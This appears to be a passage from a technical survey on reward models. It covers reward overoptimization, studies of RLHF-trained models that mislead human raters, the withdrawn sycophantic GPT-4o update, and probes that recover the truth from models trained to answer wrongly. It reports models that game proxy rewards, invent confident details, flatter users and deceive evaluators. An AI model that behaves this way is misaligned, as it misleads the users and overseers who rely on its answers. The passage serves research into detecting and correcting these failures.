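The difference is 0.6, so the model predicts a 65% chance that a rater prefers A. If the rater chooses A, the loss is 0.44. Gradient descent moves w in the direction h_A − h_B, by an amount proportional to 1 − P. With a step size of 1, w becomes (0.55, 0.75) and the predicted chance rises to 79%. Both weights increase by the same amount, because A is better on both counts and the label does not record why the rater chose it.

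Now suppose the next pair has a correct but hesitant answer, with h = (1, 1), and a wrong but confident one, with h = (0, 2). A hurried rater prefers the wrong one. The same rule changes w to (0.10, 1.20), so the reward depends almost entirely on confidence. A head trained on many such labels would be a human simulator in the sense of Christiano, Cotra and Xu.

Developers use a trained reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the developers keep the one with the highest reward, much as a robot's planner keeps its best candidate. In reinforcement learning, developers train the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. They use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far its answers have moved from those of the original model, and often subtract a penalty for this divergence from the reward.

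### Optimising against labels that are correct by definition

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a large reward model to separate a reward model's errors from its raters' errors. They defined the large model's score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90% of them. They then optimised language models against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

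The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α / 2β, where it equals α² / 4β. If α stays fixed, halving β therefore doubles both the maximum gold reward and the distance the language model can move before the gold reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

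Selection for random errors explains part of the gap between the scores. If the proxy's error is normally distributed and independent of the true reward, which is also normal, the real share of any gain in score is

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error)).

With equal variances, half of the gain in score is a gain in true reward. But under these assumptions the true reward would never fall as the score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the training data. For instance, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

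An imperfect proxy need not produce this curve, because the result depends on which answers its errors favour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a proxy that is wrong by the same constant for every answer. This proxy still ranks all answers correctly, so choosing the best of n by its score can do no harm.

More comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. In a separate check, training on four times as many comparisons gave a much better proxy, whereas going over the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. This is what one would expect from an estimation error, because the labels always reflected the gold reward and new ones corrected the proxy where it was wrong. But as in Singh and colleagues' mug task, training changed the encoder as well as the head, so it may also have restored some of the missing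 information.

Gao and colleagues also note that their experiment leaves out cases where real labels differ from what people want. They cite the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. No amount of data from their gold model could reveal such an error, because its labels are correct by definition.

### How far overoptimization persists

The benefit of more comparisons grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward is at most

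σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because comparisons give no information about answers that were not compared, and the best of a group of normal draws improves slowly as the group grows. With p = 1, the most generous case, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8σ and 300,000 allow 5.2σ. Raising the limit by one more σ would take almost 300 times as many comparisons again.

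Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, one based on log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57%. The trend held when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels. Slow improvement is weak evidence of a mismatch of concepts, because the limit applies even to a perfect learner with perfect labels.

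Collecting new labels in later rounds also helps. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes simulations in which developers repeatedly collected new comparisons and retrained the reward model. Overoptimization shrank with successive rounds, but the improvement began to level off after three, and no version eliminated the problem. VICE applies much the same idea to a robot's goal classifier.

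Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the reward gained in training was real. They normalised the two rewards to a common scale and calculated

1 − (rise in gold reward) / (rise in proxy reward),

which is 0 if the whole gain is real and 1 if none of it is. They trained small language models from two families, Qwen and Llama, against proxies from both families. After 600 steps, the unreal share was between 41% and 66% in the four combinations. In one run it was 7% at step 50 and 39% at the end. The gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty.

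Formatting and length accounted for part of the unreal gain. Stripping the formatting from the answers of a Qwen model trained against the Qwen proxy removed 35% of it. Under the Llama proxy, formatting accounted for at most 4%. Length accounted for between 14% and 30%, but this estimate is only a correlation and overlaps with formatting.

The gold reward can still fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports training runs that took their rewards from written grading criteria and were tested on questions outside the training distribution. In a medical run, the gold score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy's score climbed to 72%. In a science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so these results do not show how large the effect is in the biggest commercial systems.

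### Two reward models with the same accuracy

Wang and colleagues also asked their trained models about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. An honest model would say it could not verify them. In another test, they asked the models ordinary factual questions. The first two rows of the table show the models before reinforcement learning.

| Language model | Reward model | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
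|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident details, and models trained against it invented them nearly every time. Models trained against the Llama proxy mostly stopped answering and typically explained how to look the answer up. A reward for accuracy should produce neither outcome. Yet both proxies learned from the same pool of comparisons, and both agreed with the gold reward on 79.8% of held-out pairs. D'Amour and colleagues likewise found that other networks with equal accuracy on ordinary data can behave very differently elsewhere.

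In a further test, the questioner suggested a wrong answer, and neither proxy distinguished true answers from false ones. Answers that agreed with the suggestion got about the same proxy reward as those that did not, but their gold reward was 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations lower. Labels from the gold model could therefore have penalised the answers that agreed.

That makes an ambiguous pointer unlikely. The training prompts rarely contained false premises or unanswerable questions, so the proxies may have had too few informative pairs, which would be an estimation error. But the proxies had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and a network that small may not encode the relevant facts, in which case the information was missing from h. Fitting new heads to the frozen proxies with gold labels would help distinguish these two explanations.

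Agreement with a wrong suggestion did not become more common during training in any of the four combinations. Both proxies failed to penalise it, but neither gave extra reward for it, so doing it more would not have raised the language models' reward.

### When people approve of wrong answers

Experiments with gold reward models don't show what happens when the labels come from people who can be fooled. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all its tests, an average of 34 per program.

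For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models. One had learned from people's untimed judgments of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. They had too few human judgments of the programs to train a reward model. Instead, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people who checked programs usually tried only a few simple cases.

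They then hired 35 people to judge the arguments within three minutes each and 10 students to judge the programs within ten minutes each. The judges did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The false positive rate in the table is the share of incorrect outputs that the judges approved.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
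|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points in the run with Chatbot Arena votes. The judges' error rate was 58.5%, worse than tossing a coin. Their effort had not dropped, since they used the full three minutes on arguments from both models and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. In one example, an incorrect program passed every test that the judge wrote but only 27% of the official ones.

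As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people much less often. The faulty reward therefore caused much of the difference.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast serious doubt on the main result. They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They describe their evidence as partial, but consider the bugs enough to threaten the conclusions. They also distinguish feedback from hired annotators, which standard RLHF uses, from feedback from users.

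The criticism concerns how the models were trained. These models may well have misled people, but the experiment is no longer good evidence that ordinary training would produce models like them.

The diagnosis would be uncertain even without the bugs. If people preferred persuasive wrong answers in the training data, collecting more of their labels would have repeated the mistake, and the failure would be an ambiguous pointer. But the reward models' hidden states may also have lacked the information needed to tell a correct argument from an incorrect one. The control run does not rule this out, because it took its reward directly from the known answers, without a reward model. The programming run had no learned head, so it shows how a poor test can mislead people but not what a head on a latent state refers to.

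### When raters have no settled view

Questions about a passage have correct answers, but raters also judge whether an answer is harmful or helpful. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and that the wording or context may then determine the answer. In an analysis of two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

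The reversals alone do not show whether "harmful" is an undefined concept for a reward model. If the excluded raters were careless, better raters would fix the labels, but if they had no settled view of what is harmful, the developers would have to decide what they meant by harm. In either case, a reward model trained on the labels would still give every answer a precise score.

### What the weight vector reveals

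Engineers can read a linear head's weights directly, which might seem a quick way to find out what it rewards. Nadaf's software library, reward-lens, attempts this. It relies on how a transformer, the usual kind of language model, builds its hidden state. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Every part adds a vector to a running total, and the final total is h. Because the head is linear, the reward is also a sum:

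r = w · (starting vector) + Σ w · (vector added by each part) + b.

The library treats the model's final rescaling of h as part of w. Each term is the attribution of one part of the model, and a model with 32 layers has 64 such parts.

Nadaf applied this to about 695 pairs of answers in the Skywork model and in ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate objectives with weights that depend on the prompt. Stopping the sum early shows when the preference appears. In Skywork, the difference in reward reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers, and in ArmoRM between 64% and 78% of the way, depending on the type of question. The last MLP had one of the ten largest attributions in at least 192 of every 200 pairs in both models.

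A large attribution does not show that the reward depends on that part. To test this, Nadaf used activation patching, which replaces one part's output for the preferred answer with its output for the rejected answer and measures how the reward changes. If attributions predicted these effects, the rank correlation between the two measures across the 64 parts would be close to 1. It averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. On one Skywork pair, the last MLP had the largest attribution, 5.6, but replacing its output had almost no effect on the reward, while replacing the first MLP's output changed the reward by 30.

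Nadaf argues that other parts compensate for a missing late one, whereas nothing can replace the early processing. Compensation cannot fully explain the result for the last MLP, because no later layer exists to compensate for it. That MLP may also add nearly the same amount to both answers, so swapping them changes little. Each average comes from just three pairs, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. The results are a good reason not to treat attributions as causes, but the exact correlations could easily change with more pairs.

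The library also searches for concept directions in the hidden state by comparing texts that differ in, say, agreement or confidence. In Skywork, all six directions that Nadaf tried had a positive cosine with w, the largest being 0.34, for agreement. Adding a direction to the hidden state raised the reward in proportion to the amount added. For all six, the rise per unit was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine, as simple algebra predicts if the direction is added just before the head. The intervention therefore adds little to what the cosines already show.

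The names of these directions may also be misleading. "Confidence" and "hedging" are near opposites, yet both raised Skywork's reward. They may share some other property, such as careful writing. In a separate test with only two pairs of answers, Skywork strongly penalised sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), even though the agreement direction had raised its reward. Developers know w exactly, but they can say what the head rewards only if they also know what the numbers in h represent.

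### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

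OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

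An invented example shows how a new signal can do this without any change to the old one. Suppose the total reward is

(1 − k) × primary + k × feedback.

Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.8. If feedback has weight k and the primary signal has weight 1 − k, the frank answer leads by 0.3 − 0.9k, so the flattering answer scores higher once k exceeds one third. OpenAI's account gives neither the real weights nor the real scores.

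The checks before release did not stop the update. Tests on fixed sets of questions looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. The trial had much the same weakness as the new reward, since both relied on what users liked.

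Given the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the thumbs signal is a plausible cause. Their models did not become more sycophantic when the reward merely failed to penalise sycophancy, but they might have if a signal had given extra reward for agreement. A preference for agreement can also enter through ordinary comparisons. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues report in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) that training on Dolci, a common public preference dataset, made a model's answers more sycophantic.

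But outside researchers cannot establish the cause. The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". Finding the effect of the thumbs signal would require repeating the training without it while keeping everything else the same, then doing this for the other changes and for combinations of them. OpenAI's account reports no such runs, and outside researchers have neither the reward models nor the training data. Predicting the effect of a change in reward without a full training run is still a research problem, which *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) studies.

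If the thumbs signal was the main cause, the failure was most likely an ambiguous pointer. A thumbs-up accurately records that a user liked an answer, but millions more of them would not show whether the answer was good for that user. OpenAI had another signal that distinguished the two, and by its account the mistake was allowing that signal to have less influence. Some cases may also be undefined, because people who know all the facts can disagree about where encouragement becomes flattery. That disagreement would not explain the clearest failures, such as urging someone to act on impulse, which few people would call helpful.

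## Probing studies of whether the intended concept is present

Several of the earlier diagnoses were left unresolved because nobody had looked inside the network. For example, it is unknown whether the CoinRun agents' latent state recorded the coin's position. Researchers can study such questions with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations, which are the numbers its layers pass to one another. In a language model, these include the hidden state.

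### What a successful probe establishes

If a probe is accurate on held-out examples, the network's representation contains the information the probe was trained to detect, at least for examples of that kind. A successful new head shows the same thing. The probe's accuracy does not show that the network uses the information, or that the probe would stay accurate if a planner or a training run optimized for high probe scores.

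Researchers can test whether a network uses what a probe reads by changing the activations and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict from a language model's hidden state whether its answer to a problem would be correct. The probe worked about as well when it was given less than 1% of the numbers in the hidden state. Xu and colleagues then set the most important 1% to zero in one layer of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four choices of layer. Zeroing randomly chosen numbers instead left accuracy at 74.6%. They also tested recall of facts for one of the layers, and the model's scores changed by less than four points.

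The model therefore needs these numbers to solve problems, but it may not use them as an estimate of its own success. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen numbers may overlap with unusually large ones, whose removal could do damage for other reasons. Nadaf's work on the Skywork reward model gives a similar reason for caution, since parts with a large share in the reward sometimes had almost no effect on it.

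### Language models trained to give wrong answers

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a probe can find the truth when a model's answers are false. The researchers took eight language models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters and trained a separate copy of each on each of twelve sets of questions, which gave 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a mistaken rule when it contained the name Bob. For example, when Bob is in the prompt, a model trained on addition accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 23 + 45 = 78.

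Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on Alice's questions and then applied them to Bob's. On Alice's questions the truth and the model's output are the same, so a probe that tracks either one fits every label. The two kinds of probe give different answers only on Bob's questions, just as the direct translator and the human simulator differ only when a plan fools people.

Probes on the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer when the model gave Bob's wrong one. Early layers gave little signal of any kind, and probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed a rule for choosing a layer without using Bob's questions. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a randomly chosen true example above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The rule picks the earliest layer whose advantage over guessing is at least 95%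 of the best layer's. If the best layer scores 0.90, for example, the rule picks the first layer that scores at least 0.88.

In the hardest test, the probes trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and had to judge the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method scored 0.79. A probe trained to follow Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87 on her hard ones. The share of this gap that the best method recovered is

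(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53),

or about three quarters. Without the change in difficulty, it recovered 89%. The next table gives the best method's results on hard questions for five of the twelve sets.

| Question | Bob's mistaken rule | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | Yes if its longitude is above zero | 92% |
| Is this review positive? | Yes if it contains a word from a list of positive words | 92% |
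| Does one sentence contradict another? | Yes if the second contains a word such as "not" | 86% |
| Is this sum correct? | Yes if the first digit is one too high | 81% |
| Is this the answer to a science question? | Yes if the accompanying passage contains it | 40% |

Mallen and colleagues also trained a probe on the final layer with correct labels for Bob's questions. It scored 0.86 on his hard questions, almost the same as for Alice's, so the final layer still contained the truth. When a late-layer probe trained on Alice's labels followed Bob's output, it did so because those labels fitted two readouts. The experimenters made the pointer ambiguous by design, since they had labels that separate the two readouts and withheld them from that probe.

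They also tried contrast-consistent search, which needs almost no labels. It looks for a readout that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. Some of the proposals to ARC similarly relied on the consistency of a reporter's answers. These probes rarely followed the output, but they were less accurate to begin with. They recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions and only 15% when trained on all questions, including Bob's, even though a method that needs almost no labels should have been able to benefit from the difficult cases.

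A detector fitted to the probes' usual outputs on Alice's easy questions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones, scoring up to 0.95. It may have reacted partly to the name. But it did worst on the sets where the model had barely learned Bob's rule, which suggests that it mostly responded to a change in how the model answers. Such a detector would be useful even if no probe could identify the right answer.

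These experiments are the closest laboratory version of the search for a direct translator. A reporter learns from easy cases that people can check, and the experimenters test it on harder cases where the model's own output is wrong. But the errors were planted, which limits what the results show about ARC's worst case. Each model had also been trained to answer the same kind of question correctly when the prompt contained Alice's name, so training had rewarded it for representing the truth in a form that can be turned into "yes" or "no". ARC's difficult predictor has had no such training and may have no variable for the diamond. The wrong readouts also differ, because a late-layer probe copies what the model is about to output, whereas a human simulator works out what a person would believe.

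Smaller changes to the set-up also affected the results. When Mallen and colleagues varied the wording of the questions for one of the models, Mistral 7B, the share of the gap that contrast-consistent search recovered fell from 67% to about zero. The best supervised method still recovered 83%.

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to play a game like Taboo, in which it describes a secret word without using it. Neither the training data nor the prompt states the word, so the model has to infer it. Methods that only question the model and methods that read its activations both recovered the word. This setup avoids one artificial feature of the quirky models, which were trained to output the hidden answer in other contexts, but the secret is still an ordinary word. *Split Personality Training* (2026)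 replaces the external probe with a second personality, trained into the model, which reports on what the first one is doing. Researchers still use the quirky models as a benchmark, for example in *MechELK* (2026).

### Rewarding a model through a probe

A probe that tracks the truth could serve as a reward head. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes this way in *Features as Rewards* to reduce hallucination (stating false things as fact) in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a public chatbot with 12 billion parameters.

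The study began with about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model than Gemma, picked out each checkable claim in Gemma's answers and searched the web to decide whether the claim was supported. Its verdicts were the labels for two monitoring probes on Gemma's activations. One locates the claims in a text, and the other estimates the probability that a claim is false. When that probability is high, the system shows the model the claim in a separate context and asks the model to maintain, retract or correct it.

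Two more probes score the response and supply the reward. For a retraction, the probe estimates the probability that the model has properly withdrawn a false claim. For a correction, the probe estimates the probability that the model has replaced the claim with a true one. Both learned from Gemini's verdicts on earlier responses. Each is a small attention network that reads the activations across the whole response, so the "feature" in the paper's title is a pattern spread over many numbers. The reward is

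r = legibility × relevance × probe score,

where the original Gemma judges the first two factors in words. A response that pleases the probe but makes no sense therefore earns little.

During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the response. Training can change the text this copy processes, but not the copy or the probes. Similarly, the policy of a robot with a frozen encoder can change the scene, but not how the encoder represents it.

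After 360 training steps, the complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Of that reduction, 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which seems to make the model more careful in what follows. The other 13 came from false claims that the system fixed or withdrew. These figures include the effect of using the reward probes to pick the best of 32 responses. Without inserted corrections, the reduction was 31%, about the same as the untrained model achieved with the monitor and inserted corrections. Training on the probes' reward therefore explains only part of the improvement.

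Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,000, or 90 times as much.

The monitor caught only 56% of the false claims. The model corrected 22% of those and retracted 36%, so the system corrected or retracted about a third of all false claims.

The activations also contained information that the model's ordinary output left out. Prasad and colleagues asked the original Gemma to rate its own responses from 1 to 10, then chose the highest-rated of 256. That response was correct nearly 15 percentage points less often than the one chosen using the probes. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on Gemini's labels, while Gemma's written ratings did not draw on them. Even so, the result is a good example of a second head recovering information missing from a model's output.

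Prasad and colleagues checked in several ways whether the probes still tracked the facts after training. The share of responses that Gemini judged successful rose throughout training, with most of the gain by step 300. This share would not have risen if the model had mainly learned to exploit the reward probes. When they ran the reward probes on the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's, the responses that the probes selected were successful about as often, although this check covered only one training run. The trained model's answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the original model's, so it was not simply making fewer claims. Scores on ten standard benchmarks hardly changed, and the largest fall was two points on a test of general knowledge.

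The main weakness is that Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results. If it consistently accepts a certain kind of false claim, the probes will learn to reward such claims and the evaluation will count them as successes, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments with a gold reward model. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand for such errors. Optimizing against a probe can also degrade it, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might change their result.

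Bhalla and colleagues use similar readings to correct a reward that favours something the designers did not intend. If s(x, y) measures how strongly an answer y to a prompt x expresses the unwanted concept, the corrected reward is

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s(x, y).

Suppose a flattering answer has a reward of 1.3 and a flattery score of 0.9, and a frank answer has 1.0 and 0.1. The frank answer ranks higher once λ exceeds 0.375. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote 5% of the training examples to teach the model a trait such as overconfidence, and then corrected the reward. The correction substantially reduced the trait, though the size of the reduction varied by trait.

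To find unwanted concepts, they test which internal features differ most between the preferred and rejected answers in a dataset and show these features to the designers. The designers can then say which of several concepts they meant, which a preference label alone does not record. This partly resolves the problem of an ambiguous pointer, but only where people can recognise the feature as a concept.

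### Redirecting an agent by editing its activations

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found a representation of the goal's location inside an agent and tried to change it. The network comes from the same project as the CoinRun agent. It sees a picture of a maze and was trained with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right 5 by 5 squares during training. In tests with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

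Whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner is partly predictable. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the two separate at some square. Three distances, including the distance from that square to the cheese, predicted the outcome in 82% of mazes, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71%.

About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at them and found eleven that are active where the cheese is. They then replaced the activations of these eleven channels with ones recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely move at the square where the paths separate changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the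 location of the cheese.

Next, they removed the cheese and set a single number in one channel to a large positive value, to see whether the agent would go to the corresponding square. Their measure was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path,

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

In 13 by 13 mazes, the probability per move averaged 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all eleven channels raised it to 0.695. These figures are not the rates at which the agent reached the target. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.695, the agent would walk straight to the target only about 3% of the time, although it could also arrive after a wrong turn.

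Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways that Mini and colleagues did not find. The edits worked least well for squares far from the usual route to the top right. In other edits, subtracting the difference that cheese makes to the activations made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to go there.

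This helps answer the question that CoinRun left open. The maze agent's network represents the cheese's position even in mazes unlike those it trained on, so missing information about the cheese is unlikely to be why the agent heads for the corner. The remaining explanation is an estimation error, and the same would be true of CoinRun if the encoder kept the coin's position. Nobody has reported the same analysis for the CoinRun agent.

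For theorists, the experiment is a small success in directing an agent toward something through its own representation, without new labels. It was possible because the channels look like maps of the maze and a person could recognise the cheese on them by eye. A person can't read LeWorldModel's latent state this way.

### Categories that models and people draw differently

In all these experiments, the researchers chose concepts they expected the network to share, such as whether a sum is correct or where the cheese is. Other studies examine how closely networks' concepts match human ones in general.

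Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026), in *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, compared the category judgments of AI systems and people. A model may answer "Is a car a vehicle?" by recalling its training data, so they also asked questions that few people would write down, such as whether an olive is a vehicle. The objects and categories came from a psychological study by Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis. Some models classified "words" as vehicles and clothing, several vegetables as fruit, and objects from unrelated categories as weapons.

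These differences may have different causes. Many vegetables are fruit to a botanist, and nearly any heavy object can be a weapon, so people who know all the facts might also disagree about some of these cases. The designers would then have to decide what they mean by the word. Ambiguity doesn't explain counting words as vehicles, which looks like either a different concept or an error on a strange question.

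Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, developed a test that can help to tell these apart. They note that a short exam is enough to test a person's understanding, because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Let f* be the correct interpretation, which assigns 1 to every valid example of the concept and 0 to everything else. A set of questions S is a keystone if any interpretation a person might have that matches f* on S also matches it on every other question. If a model interprets the concept in a way no person would, it can answer every question in S correctly and still differ from f* on other questions. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding.

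An ambiguous pointer has the same form, with the designers' labels in place of the exam.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Models that gave a correct definition still misclassified about 28% of examples, where guessing would give 50%. (The paper doubles this rate so that guessing scores 1, and reports 0.55.) These models also failed 40% of the time when producing an example and 40% when editing one. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that they did not.

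A model that fails in this way might have a consistent concept that differs from the human one, or it might apply no single concept. To distinguish these possibilities, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example or a non-example, then asked them in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, which suggests that it has no stable concept to compare with the human one. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself about 2% of the time but failed 39% of the production tasks. Its errors more plausibly reflect a consistent difference in concepts, although a model that misjudges an example when writing it may repeat the mistake when checking it.

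The comparison with people is weaker than the measurements of the models. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that a person who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes. All the models they tested are more than a year old, and current models may make these mistakes less often.

Some apparent differences between models' and people's concepts are not real. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) compares the colours that models and people choose for words. On the words with the largest errors, models chose the same square of blue for "apple", "toad" and "axolotl". The paper interprets this as a default answer that ignores the word, so it is not evidence that the models associate apples with blue. Other errors, such as pink for "ruby", may reflect a real difference in association.

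Designers can reduce at least one kind of mismatch by training a model further. Google DeepMind (2025) adjusted a vision model to match human judgments of similarity, which moved pictures of two dogs closer together in its latent space and pictures of an owl and a truck further apart. This kind of change would affect any embedding reward based on that space.

### Whether networks converge on the same representations

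In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that as networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even when some are trained on text and others on images. If capable networks all end up with much the same representation of the world, large conceptual mismatches should become rarer.

One way to measure this is to give two networks the same inputs and list each input's nearest neighbours in each latent space. The score is the share of neighbours the lists have in common. Another measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once.

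Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, retested the evidence by comparing similarity scores with those that random pairings produce, because scores can rise by chance when networks are larger or when researchers compare many pairs of layers. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the upward trend in CKA and similar measures largely disappeared, but the trend in shared neighbours remained. The networks' representations became more similar in which inputs are close to one another, but did not show the same similarity in how close those inputs are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the trend in CKA, because of how it handles the choice of the best layer. They consider it an open question whether the overall geometry converges.

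The difference between preserving neighbours and preserving distances matters when an engineer replaces an encoder. If a reward head gives each state the average label of its nearest labelled neighbours, and those neighbours are largely the same under the old and new encoders, the rewards will be nearly the same too. An embedding reward depends on the distances themselves, so keeping the same neighbours would not be enough to preserve it.

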